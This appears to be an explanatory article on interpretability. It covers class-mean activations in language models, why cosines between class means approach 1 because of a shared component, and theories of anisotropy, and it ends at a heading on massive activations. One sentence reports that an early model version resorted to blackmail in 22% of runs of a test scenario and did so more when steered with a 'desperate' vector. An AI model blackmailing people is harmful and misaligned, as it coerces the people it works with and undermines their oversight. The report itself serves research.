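# Shared directions in transformer activations and the recovery of small class differences

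## What are class-mean activations, and how are they compared?

A language model represents each piece of a text as a long list of numbers and revises it many times before predicting the next word. These lists are the model's activations. A class-mean activation is their average over many texts with the same label, such as sad stories, French sentences or deceptive answers. Researchers compare class means to find out whether and where a model's activations separate one kind of text from another. This is difficult because the means of quite different classes often point in nearly the same direction.

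In a small experiment posted on an online forum, an independent researcher gave GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, 20 prompts of the form "[Thing] is", such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". Five of the topics were politically controversial, five morally controversial, five neutral and abstract, and five neutral and concrete. The researcher took GPT-2's vector at the last word of each prompt and scored every pair by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. All the pairs scored so high that the scores were useless for telling topics apart. The researcher then subtracted the average of the vectors from each one and scored the pairs again. Groups now appeared in the model's last layer, but they separated social abstractions from physical things, with no clear axis for the controversy the researcher was looking for.

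This forum study used an old model and five prompts per group, so it is weak evidence about how models represent controversy. Its useful part is the middle step, where the researcher suspected that most of the similarity came from the prompts' common structure, since all 20 have the same form and end in the same word.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. For example, the word "cat" might become token 1777 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, master's thesis). The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network works on each token separately. Each of these two parts computes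 a vector and adds it to the token's current vector.

The running sum is called the residual stream. In a toy model with two numbers per token, a token might enter a layer as (1, 2). Attention adds (1, 0), the feed-forward network adds (0, 1), and (2, 3) goes on to the next layer. Real vectors are much longer. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model Braun used for the thesis experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector.

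In most work on class means, an activation is the residual-stream vector of one token after one layer. Early layers tend to hold grammar and local word meaning, while later ones hold more abstract content, so each class mean is specific to one layer. Braun therefore fixed a layer (the 13th) before computing anything.

### One vector per text, one mean per class

A story of 200 tokens has 200 activations at every layer, but comparing stories requires one vector per story. The simplest choice is to keep only the last token's activation. The usual reason, given in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), is that in a model that reads from left to right, only the last token has had access to the whole text. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages over all tokens and so dilutes a signal that is active in only a few of them. Max pooling keeps the largest value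 of each coordinate, which preserves brief signals but also lets in outliers. For a text with the three token vectors (1, 1), (0, 5) and (2, 3), last-token reading gives (2, 3), mean pooling gives (1, 3) and max pooling gives (2, 5). *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for ways of reducing a text's activations to one vector, compares 19 of the many refinements, including averages over only the content words or only the names in a text.

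No single method, whether averaging over tokens, taking the last token or max pooling, works best in every case. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors meant to capture which language a text is in worked better with averaging than with the last token. The paper's explanation is that language identity spreads over the whole sequence, while the last token is often a punctuation mark. In *Measuring Concept Content*, which looked for environmental, social and governance content in text, the last token did best on the environmental task and max pooling did best on the other two. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tested two large open models and found averaging informative at early layers but noticeably less stable than the last token, especially on one of its two datasets. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports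 that taking directions from averaged states and scores from the maximum over tokens never beat using the last token.

Averaging over positions may suit properties that show in every sentence, while a single position may suit properties that the model has combined information about by a known point. Many studies choose that point carefully. Braun reads the vector at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, where the two versions of the text differ. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the formatting tokens between a user's message and the model's reply, and the number of these tokens varies by model.

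With one vector per text, the class mean is an ordinary average. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) writes it as

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} h_{c,i}$$

where $h_{c,i}$ is the vector of the i-th text in class c and $n_c$ is the number of texts in that class. Suppose two sad stories have the vectors (2, 3) and (4, 5), and two joyful stories have (3, 2) and (5, 4). The sad mean is (3, 4) and the joyful mean is (4, 3).

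In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then across the stories for each emotion. Averaging over this many stories tends to cancel what varies between them, such as the plot or the names, but keeps what they all have in common, including everything the sad stories share with the joyful ones.

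### The operations, on four small vectors

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For the two class means above it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself: for (3, 4), the square root of 9 + 16, which is 5. The joyful mean also has length 5. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths,

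$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

and gives 24 / 25 = 0.96 here. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular, as with (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and −1 means opposite. Length drops out of the measure, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine of exactly 1. In two dimensions 0.96 is a modest coincidence. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so a value of 0.96 there means that something holds the two vectors together.

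The projection of a vector onto a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction. It equals the dot product of the vector with the direction scaled to length 1. The sad mean scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), so the projection of the first sad story, (2, 3), onto it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

A linear probe also takes a dot product, but its weights are trained to separate labelled examples, and it compares the result with a cutoff. For the four stories, the weights (−1, 1) and a cutoff of 0 separate the sad stories from the joyful ones, because each sad story scores 1 and each joyful story scores −1.

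| Text | Vector | Projection onto the sad mean | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad story 1 | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 1 |
| Sad story 2 | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 1 |
| Joyful story 1 | (3, 2) | 3.4 | −1 |
| Joyful story 2 | (5, 4) | 6.2 | −1 |

The difference of means gives a direction without any training, by subtracting one class mean from the other. In the toy example, (3, 4) − (4, 3) = (−1, 1), which matches the probe's weights. With real activations the two usually differ, because the probe's training also takes into account how the texts scatter around their means. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) computes each from 50 texts that show a concept and 50 that lack or oppose it.

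Principal components describe how a set of vectors spreads out, without using labels. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most after subtracting their overall mean, here (3.5, 3.5). For the four stories, this is the diagonal (1, 1), which accounts for 80% of the variance. The second component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, here (−1, 1), and accounts for the other 20%. The difference between sad and joyful lies entirely along this second component.

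Steering changes a model's activations while the model runs. *Creating Steering Vectors* gives the standard form, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction for a concept and $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive strength pushes the output towards the concept, and a negative one pushes it away. Adding 2 × (−1, 1) to the second joyful story's activation changes it from (5, 4) to (3, 6) and raises its probe score from −1 to 3.

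### What researchers do with class means

Class means can be used to detect concepts. If a class mean, or the difference between two, gives a direction for a concept, then the projection of a new activation onto that direction should measure how strongly the concept is present. An early and influential paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), took dot products between such a vector for short-sighted choices and the activations of single tokens. In a text about eating cake, the phrase "just a small one now" scored positive, and the part where the model puts off eating the cake scored negative. Sofroniew and colleagues tested their emotion vectors with prompts that differed only in one number. The projection onto the vector for "afraid" increased as the dose of a painkiller a user claimed to have taken rose to dangerous levels, which is hard to explain by word choice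 alone. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tests detection with a linear probe, scored by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. An AUC of 1.000 means that a linear boundary separates the two classes completely.

Detection shows that the information is present, while steering tests whether the model's output depends on it. Sofroniew and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings (the system that ranks chess players). They then repeated the trial while adding emotion vectors to the activations at the words for some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same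 study, reports that an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs of a test scenario, and that steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate. These effects are averages, however, and Braun's thesis started from the finding that steering with differences of means works well for some behaviours and poorly for others, and that on some inputs it shifts the model's behaviour in the wrong direction.

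Mapping is the use that depends most on comparing classes with one another. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of their 171 emotion vectors. Fear was close to anxiety and sadness was close to grief, while joy and sadness had a negative cosine. The first principal component explained 26% of the variance, ordered the emotions from unpleasant to pleasant, and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models, with only nine stories per emotion, and reported peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83.

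Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared mean activations for different characters. They instructed three open models to play 275 roles and collected 1,200 responses per role. They discarded responses that did not express the role, then averaged the activations over the response tokens of the rest to get one vector per role. In all three models, the first principal component of these vectors ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers. They also subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the mean activation for the model's ordinary behaviour. At the middle layer, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component, so the biggest difference among the roles was roughly how much each one resembled the default assistant.

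Each of these maps shows class means with a shared component removed. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean across emotions before making any comparisons, and Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean across roles. Van der Ben and colleagues removed directions they had found in neutral texts, because the raw average for an emotion "still mixes emotion-specific and general linguistic features". The table above shows the same problem on a small scale. The second joyful story has a larger projection onto the sad mean (6.2) than the first sad story does (3.6), although a probe separates the two moods without error.

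The shared component is the part of the activations that all the classes have in common, and the class-specific part is what remains of a class mean after the shared component is removed. When the shared component is large, a cosine near 1 between two class means is very weak evidence about whether the model separates the classes. Subtracting a vector evidently helps, but the GPT-2 experiment doesn't establish what that vector contained. It might have reflected the common wording, or some fixed feature of the model such as massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates that hardly depend on the text. It is also unclear which average to subtract, and whether the groups that appear afterwards reflect the classes or chance variation in a small sample. The model may also use the shared component, in which case deleting it during a run could harm the model's output.

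## Why can two class means point almost the same way and still differ?

Suppose that every activation at some layer contains the same fixed vector b, whatever the text. Averaging over the texts of a class does not change b, so each class mean has the form

$$\mu_c = b + \delta_c$$

where b is the shared component and $\delta_c$ is the class-specific part. If b is much longer than the class-specific parts, every class mean points roughly along b, and the cosine between any two of them is close to 1. The difference between the classes is still there in full, because subtracting one mean from the other cancels b and leaves $\delta_1 - \delta_2$.

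Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, used this decomposition to explain why raw averages make poor steering vectors. They wrote the i-th activation from a dataset as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the behaviour the dataset shows, $\alpha_i$ is its strength in that activation, and $v_i$ is everything peculiar to that activation. If the $v_i$ vary independently around zero, they cancel in a large average, and the mean approaches $\alpha f + b$, with $\alpha$ the average strength. The class-specific part is then $\alpha f$. The weak point is the assumption that b is constant: a shared direction whose strength varies from text to text can leave a different amount in each class mean, and then it does not cancel.

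### The cosine formula

The dot product of two class means expands into four terms:

$$(b+\delta_1)\cdot(b+\delta_2) = \lVert b\rVert^2 + b\cdot\delta_1 + b\cdot\delta_2 + \delta_1\cdot\delta_2$$

In the simplest case the class-specific parts have equal length and are perpendicular to b and to each other. The last three terms are then zero, and by Pythagoras each mean has the squared length $\lVert b\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Dividing gives

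$$\cos(\mu_1,\mu_2) = \frac{\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2+\lVert\delta\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{1+r^2}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert b\rVert}$$

Let b have length 10 and each class-specific part length 1, as in the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Then r is 0.1 and the cosine is 1/1.01, or 0.990. Without b, the vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The distance between the two vectors is 1.41 with or without b. Because the formula squares r, the cosine gets close to 1 even at moderate values of r. It is 0.5 when r is 1, 0.8 when r is 0.5 and 0.92 when r is 0.3.

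The class-specific parts need not be perpendicular to each other. If their cosine is $\rho$, the cosine of the means becomes $(1+\rho r^2)/(1+r^2)$. At $r = 0.1$, this ranges only from 0.980, when the parts are exact opposites, to 1, when they are identical. The cosine does not reflect a class difference that lies along $b$. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 0) and (11, 0, 0) have a cosine of exactly 1, although a cutoff at 10.5 on the first coordinate separates them.

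In practice b is unknown, so people usually subtract the average of the class means instead. In the example, this changes the cosine from 0 to −1. The average of any two class means lies halfway between them, so subtracting it always leaves two opposite vectors. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves more generally that if K vectors have equal lengths after their average is subtracted, their mean pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and about −0.006 for 171.

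*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the layer 6 activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model, into clusters and compared the cluster centres. Their mean pairwise cosine was 0.362 before the common offset was subtracted and 0.002 after. The drop shows that the offset produced the original 0.362. The paper describes the second value as consistent with centres that spread evenly around the origin, but with many centres of similar length, the mean after subtraction would be near zero for almost any arrangement. Learning how the clusters relate to one another therefore requires comparing individual pairs.

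### Why averages look more alike than single texts

The activations of single texts also differ from their class mean, often by far more than the class means differ from each other. Suppose each activation in the example includes a scatter vector of length 15 in a random direction. In thousands of dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular to b and to one another, so the squared lengths add, and each activation has a squared length of about 100 + 1 + 225 = 326. Two activations from different classes share only b, so their cosine is about 100/326, or 0.31.

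Averaging over n texts divides the squared length of the scatter by n and does not change b. With 1,000 texts per class, the squared length of the scatter falls from 225 to 0.225, and the cosine between the two means is 100/101.225, or about 0.99. Averaging cancels most of the scatter without bringing the classes closer together.

| Texts per average | Cosine, different classes | Cosine, two samples of one class |
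|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.310 |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 0.969 | 0.978 |
| 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.998 |

The gap between the last two columns is small in every row. When each mean averages ten texts, the scatter left in it has a length of 4.7, while the class-specific part has a length of 1, so the difference between two such means would be mostly noise.

The effect does not require everything to be perpendicular. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) uses the identity that the average cosine over all pairs from two sets equals the dot product of the sets' mean unit vectors (each vector is scaled to length 1 before averaging). Dividing this dot product by the lengths of the two means gives the cosine between them. A mean's length is less than 1 whenever the texts in its class point in different directions. If both classes are equally scattered, the cosine between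 the means equals the average cosine between texts of different classes divided by the average cosine between texts of the same class. In the example this is 0.307/0.310, or 0.99 again. So the cosine between two class means approaches 1 whenever texts from different classes are nearly as similar on average as texts from the same class, even if both average similarities are low.

*Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the same bias in an older type of model that has one fixed vector per word. The paper averaged each word's vectors over separately trained versions of a model and found that the averages were shorter than the original vectors, which raised the cosines between different words.

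### How large is the shared component in real models?

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) report measurements that fit the formula. At each layer, they averaged the activations of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a large sample of web text, which gives one average for "October", another for "was", and so on. The typical distance of these averages from their common mean, divided by the length of that mean, is roughly r.

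| Model and layers | Distance / length of common mean | Cosine the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 1–10 | 0.69–0.82 | 0.60–0.68 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layers 11–26 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.64–0.73 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the ratios, not measured, and assumes that every token is at the average distance. Gemma-2, an open model from Google, has much larger ratios near its input (3.07 at layer 0), where the common mean is still short.

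In GPT-2's last two layers, the token averages move further apart even though the cosine between them rises. Between layers 10 and 12, the typical distance of a token average from the common mean grew from 68 to 115. The length of the common mean grew from 99 to 379, which raises the formula's cosine from 0.68 to 0.92. Someone who looked only at raw cosines would probably conclude, wrongly, that GPT-2 merges its tokens just before the output.

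These averages are for individual token types, not classes of text. Sad and joyful stories contain mostly the same frequent tokens, so much of the difference between "October" and "was" cancels when both kinds of story contain both words. The ratio for classes of text is therefore probably smaller, and the raw cosine higher, than in the table. Activations also vary considerably around each average. Adler and colleagues found that, with all coordinates weighted equally, token identity explained 90% of the variance at GPT-2's input but only about 25% by layer 11.

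*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports a case that is closer to comparing groups of people or texts. Robbani gave Mistral-7B, another open model, descriptions of survey respondents from 169 demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 30 to 49, and took one vector per group. The length of the mean vector was 0.95 times the vectors' average length. In the formula this ratio is the square root of the cosine, so the cosine should be about 0.90, and the median over pairs at layer 17 was 0.90. The corresponding r is 0.33. This agreement is a weak test of the theory, because for vectors of equal length the identity above almost guarantees that the average cosine matches the squared ratio. It does show that the relative length of the mean is enough to predict how alike a set of vectors will look. Robbani's vectors come from single prompts with nearly identical wording,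 so they do not show how large r is for averages over varied texts.

### Analyses that a constant b distorts

The shared direction affects raw cosines most directly. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), a small preprint, all the contexts had raw cosines above 0.999 with one another, which by the formula puts r below about 0.03. The paper matched 19 of 20 contexts correctly after subtracting each feature's average and keeping only whether the feature was above it. The second step may have contributed to this result, since gains from subtraction alone tend to be modest. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares models' similarity judgments about words with those of people, found that subtraction slightly improved accuracy for most models. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), a regression built on cosines between hidden states reached an average R² of 0.493 with raw vectors and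 0.569 with centred ones.

The shared vector b can also change which neighbours are nearest by cosine, though not always for the worse. When b is long, ranking by cosine amounts to ranking by ordinary distance, ignoring any difference along b. When b is removed, cosine ranks by the angle between the vectors that remain. Suppose the query is (10, 3, 0) and the candidates are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 3, 1.5). The raw cosines are 0.982 and 0.990, so the nearest neighbour is (10, 3, 1.5). Removing the shared 10 from all three vectors changes the cosines to 1 and 0.894, so the nearest neighbour becomes the first candidate. Which result is better depends on whether the lengths of the remaining vectors carry meaning.

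In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much b contributes to the poor performance of nearest-neighbour classification. They had three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters play 30 personas in long dialogues, and tried to identify the persona from the last activation before each reply. A classifier that used the ten nearest neighbours by cosine reached AUCs of 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57 on the three models, while a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80. Subtracting the mean changed the neighbour scores by less than 0.005, so a constant b cannot explain the gap. The likelier cause is scatter unrelated to persona, which dominates both distances and angles. The gap was much smaller for classifying the sentiment of single sentences.

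Steering with a raw class mean adds b along with the class-specific part. In the running example, b accounts for 99% of the squared length of the added vector. Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using average activations over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the raw average at layer 15 gave 29.2% accuracy over six tasks. Subtracting the mean of ordinary activations before adding it raised accuracy to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English–French translation, and subtraction did not help at every layer.

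In GPT-2 XL, the raw average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all had their largest dot products with the same five vocabulary items, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtraction, fantasy gave "enchanted", science fiction gave "interstellar" and sports gave "victorious".

Decompositions that skip centring use capacity to represent b. For example, principal components computed without subtracting the mean $\mu$ come from the ordinary covariance matrix plus $\mu\mu^\top$, and when the mean is long, this added term determines the first component. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that in four embedding models with long means, the first uncentred component matched the direction of the mean to four decimal places.

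A constant offset in the activations also affects sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. A feature switches on when the dot product of its weights with the activation is high enough, and the offset adds the same amount to that dot product for every input. If that amount is strongly negative, the feature never switches on and is called dead. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 75% of features were dead by the end of training on one layer of the protein model ESM3. Starting the autoencoder's bias at the centre of the activations kept that share near zero.

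### Analyses that a constant b leaves alone

Several standard methods remove or absorb $b$ by construction. Here $w$ is a probe's weights, $a$ is its intercept (the adjustable constant that sets the cutoff), and $d$ is any fixed direction.

| Analysis | Why b has no effect |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | $(b+\delta_1)-(b+\delta_2)=\delta_1-\delta_2$ |
| Linear probe with an intercept | $w\cdot x + a = w\cdot(x-b) + (a + w\cdot b)$, so the intercept absorbs b |
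| Standard PCA | The method subtracts the mean of the data, and b with it |
| Ranking texts by projection on a fixed direction | Every text's score contains the same extra term, $b\cdot d$ |

In the last row, subtracting b from the texts cannot change their order along a given direction, but the choice of direction can. A raw class mean points mostly along b, so ranking texts by their projection onto it mostly reflects how far they extend along b. A joyful story can therefore have a larger projection onto the sad mean than a sad story does.

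An offset shared by all activations doesn't change the ordinary distances between them, so a text can be classified by assigning it to the nearer class mean. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) classified correct and incorrect answers this way in nine models, within a small subspace chosen using the labels. The AUC came within 0.02 of a trained linear probe's, so the two means contained nearly all the usable information, whatever their raw cosine was.

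### What a cosine of 0.99 leaves open

Even when two classes can be told apart, texts from different classes can have a higher average cosine than texts from the same class. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on two datasets in succession and compared its activations for material from each. The average cosine between the two groups was usually larger than the average within the more recent group, yet a linear probe could tell them apart. The paper suggests this is probably because the recent group is more spread out. In the running example, if one class has scatter of length 10 and the other of length 15, the average cosine is 0.39 between the classes and 0.31 within the more scattered one. The probe in *Fresh in memory* relied on a direction with little variance, and the two groups overlapped completely along the first two principal components.

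How well a linear boundary separates two classes depends on the distance between their means relative to the scatter along the line joining them. The cosine between the means does not measure that scatter. In the running example, the means have a cosine of 0.99 and are 1.41 apart, regardless of how the scatter is distributed. If scatter of length 15 spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its standard deviation in any one direction is only 0.23. The means are then six standard deviations apart, and for bell-shaped scatter the AUC is 1.000. If the same scatter spreads evenly over only ten dimensions that include the class difference, the standard deviation is 4.7 and the AUC is 0.58, barely better than guessing.

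## Where does the shared component come from?

The size of the shared component differs greatly between models, even on the same texts. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia through three open models and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. The average cosine between activations from different prompts was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. These values changed little from layer to layer, leaving out the last layer, where a final normalisation step alters the activations drastically. The activations grew longer with depth, so the shared component must have grown at roughly the same rate.

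When every activation is scaled to length 1, the identity for average cosines above implies that the common mean accounts for about 20% of the squared length in Llama and Mistral and about 80% in Pythia. Even at 20%, two averages, each over 1,000 texts, have a cosine of about 0.996. All three models received the same prompts, so the content and layout of Wikipedia cannot explain the difference between 20% and 80%, which must come from the models' architecture or training.

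*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) makes a similar comparison for token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. It measures the mean vector of the embedding table and the average cosine between pairs of tokens in six models.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
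| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has a mean vector about 60 times as long as Llama's because its embeddings are larger in scale. Shravan concludes that it is about 60 times as anisotropic, but the cosines, which do not depend on scale, do not support this. If the vectors in each table have similar lengths, a typical one is roughly 100 long in GPT-OSS and roughly 1 long in Llama, and the mean accounts for 5% of the squared length in GPT-OSS and 13% in Llama. Shravan suggests that a large vocabulary, long training and the use of one table for both input and output might have caused the larger scale, but did not test the idea. By cosine, SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six models, has the most anisotropic embeddings.

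### Rare tokens and the training objective

Researchers knew about anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into few directions, before large language models existed. Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that word vectors share a large mean and a few dominant directions, which reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. Ethayarajh extended the finding to BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 in 2019.

In the same year, Gao and colleagues proposed a cause in the training objective. To predict the next token, a model compares its final activation $h$ with an output vector $w_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and converts the dot products into probabilities $p_i$. After each prediction, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the output vectors by

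$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. A token that almost never comes next therefore moves away from $h$ at nearly every step. Suppose two activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), a rare token has a probability of 0.01 each time, and the step size is 1. The two steps add up to (−0.2, 0). The parts in which the activations differ cancel, and the push against their shared direction remains. All rare tokens receive this push, so they end up close together whatever they mean. In models that use one table for both input and output, the crowded vectors also enter at the first layer.

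The push is uniform only if the activations already share a direction, which this account does not explain. It also does not explain why the average of the whole table should move. Both the $p_i$ and the $y_i$ sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so the changes to the output vectors sum to zero, and the correct token gains along $h$ what the other tokens lose. If the output table is separate from the input table, plain gradient descent leaves its average unchanged.

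The optimiser may help produce the shared component. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each coordinate's step by an estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so this division enlarges their steps relative to those of common tokens. The updates to the token embeddings then no longer sum to zero, and the average embedding can drift. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk made this argument in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025).

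An experiment that changed only the training objective provides direct evidence for the role of frequency. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) trained small eight-layer models on about 10 million tokens, mostly transcribed speech and texts for children. Ordinary training assigns all of the target probability to the correct token. The modified training gave part of it to tokens with similar grammatical roles, so a rare verb also received updates when other verbs appeared.

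The paper measured frequency bias using pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. It compared accuracy when the grammatical sentence has the more common words with accuracy when it has the rarer ones. In standard models the gap was as high as 13.7%. Smoothing reduced both this bias and the average cosine between activations, and the two measures correlated across models. This is good evidence that the objective contributes to anisotropy in a small model, but it doesn't show how much the objective contributes in a large one, whose training data contains even rare tokens many times.

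### Does self-attention produce it?

Rare tokens don't seem to fully explain anisotropy, because it also appears in models without a large vocabulary. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found a high average cosine in at least one layer of every model they tested that reads characters or bytes. The average seemed to be highest in the models that also predict characters or bytes. Speech transformers had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Vision transformers varied more, with hardly any anisotropy in MiT and little in ViT. Most convolutional vision networks, which don't use self-attention in the same way, had evenly spread activations.

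Rare words therefore cannot be the only cause. The comparison with convolutional networks is weaker evidence against attention itself, because the two kinds of network differ in many other ways.

Godey and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. In self-attention, each token has a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that sum to 1. The researchers added the same random vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block. As they lengthened this vector, the attention weights became sharper, meaning more of the weight went to fewer tokens. Short vectors had only a small effect. The block's outputs also had a slightly higher average cosine than its inputs, whatever the length of the added vector.

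A short calculation shows how a shared vector can sharpen attention. Write each query as an average plus a remainder, $\bar q + q'_i$, and each key as $\bar k + k'_j$. The score of token j for query i is then

$$q_i\cdot k_j = \bar q\cdot k'_j + q'_i\cdot k'_j + (\bar q + q'_i)\cdot \bar k$$

The last term is the same for every j, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax, so the shared part of the keys has no effect on the attention weights. The shared part of the queries affects the weights through $\bar q\cdot k'_j$, which gives certain tokens higher scores for every query. A longer shared vector in the input makes this term larger.

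To see whether this happens in practice, Godey and colleagues examined saved checkpoints from a BERT model's training. The average query and the average key drifted onto a common line, pointing in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last, while attention became sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that the shared component is a by-product. The experiment on the untrained block shows only that a shared vector sharpens attention. In the checkpoints, the drift and the sharpening occur together in one model, but this doesn't establish that training drifted the queries and keys because it favours sharp attention.

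They also found that in some models, including GPT-2 and the speech model HuBERT, layers with a longer mean vector did not reliably have a higher average cosine. This does not show that anisotropy sometimes has a cause other than a shared direction, because the length of the mean depends on scale here too, and activations grow with depth. If every activation is rescaled to length 1, a high average cosine always implies a long mean.

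Machina and Mercer reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the larger Pythia models have isotropic (evenly spread) embedding spaces and traced this to the final normalisation step. This seems to conflict with the cosine of 0.8 that Schulte and Rügamer found in Pythia-6.9B, but their figure leaves out the last layer. Pythia may have a large shared component in most layers and lose it at the end. The cosine ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 among transformers given the same text, so "inherent" is too strong a word. Attention may well contribute to the shared component, but other features of a model determine its size.

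### An account from learning dynamics

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, look for the cause in how gradients change a layer's weights. They assume that activations close to a central point lie near a smooth, curved surface. A small displacement from that point has a part of size t along the surface and, because the surface curves, a part of roughly t² at right angles to it. If t is 0.1, the parts are about 0.1 and 0.01. The gradient for a layer's weights multiplies the error signal by the displacement, so in this example directions along the surface receive updates about ten times as large. The layer then relies more on those directions, which biases later gradients further towards them.

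In this account, t should be smallest for common tokens. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of common tokens did stay closer to their own averages during training, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1.

In their main test, Bernas and colleagues found the directions in which each of ten models' activations varied most during early training, and compared the gradients along them with those along an equal number of perpendicular directions. Early in training, the gradients often had at least ten times as much energy (squared size) along the main directions as along the perpendicular ones. This ratio usually fell later in training. In EuroBERT-610m, it fell from 21 to 2.3 at the middle layer but rose from 69 to 256 at the output of the first layer.

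Part of this result would be expected even if the error signals were random, because a weight gradient is a sum of error signals multiplied by activations and so tends to be large wherever the activations vary most. A second test, which removed the main directions and measured how evenly the remaining gradient was spread, usually supported the theory but gave some small or negative effects late in training. The study also subtracts the mean from the activations first, so its theory might explain why variation is concentrated in a few directions, but it does not explain a constant vector b.

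### Massive activations

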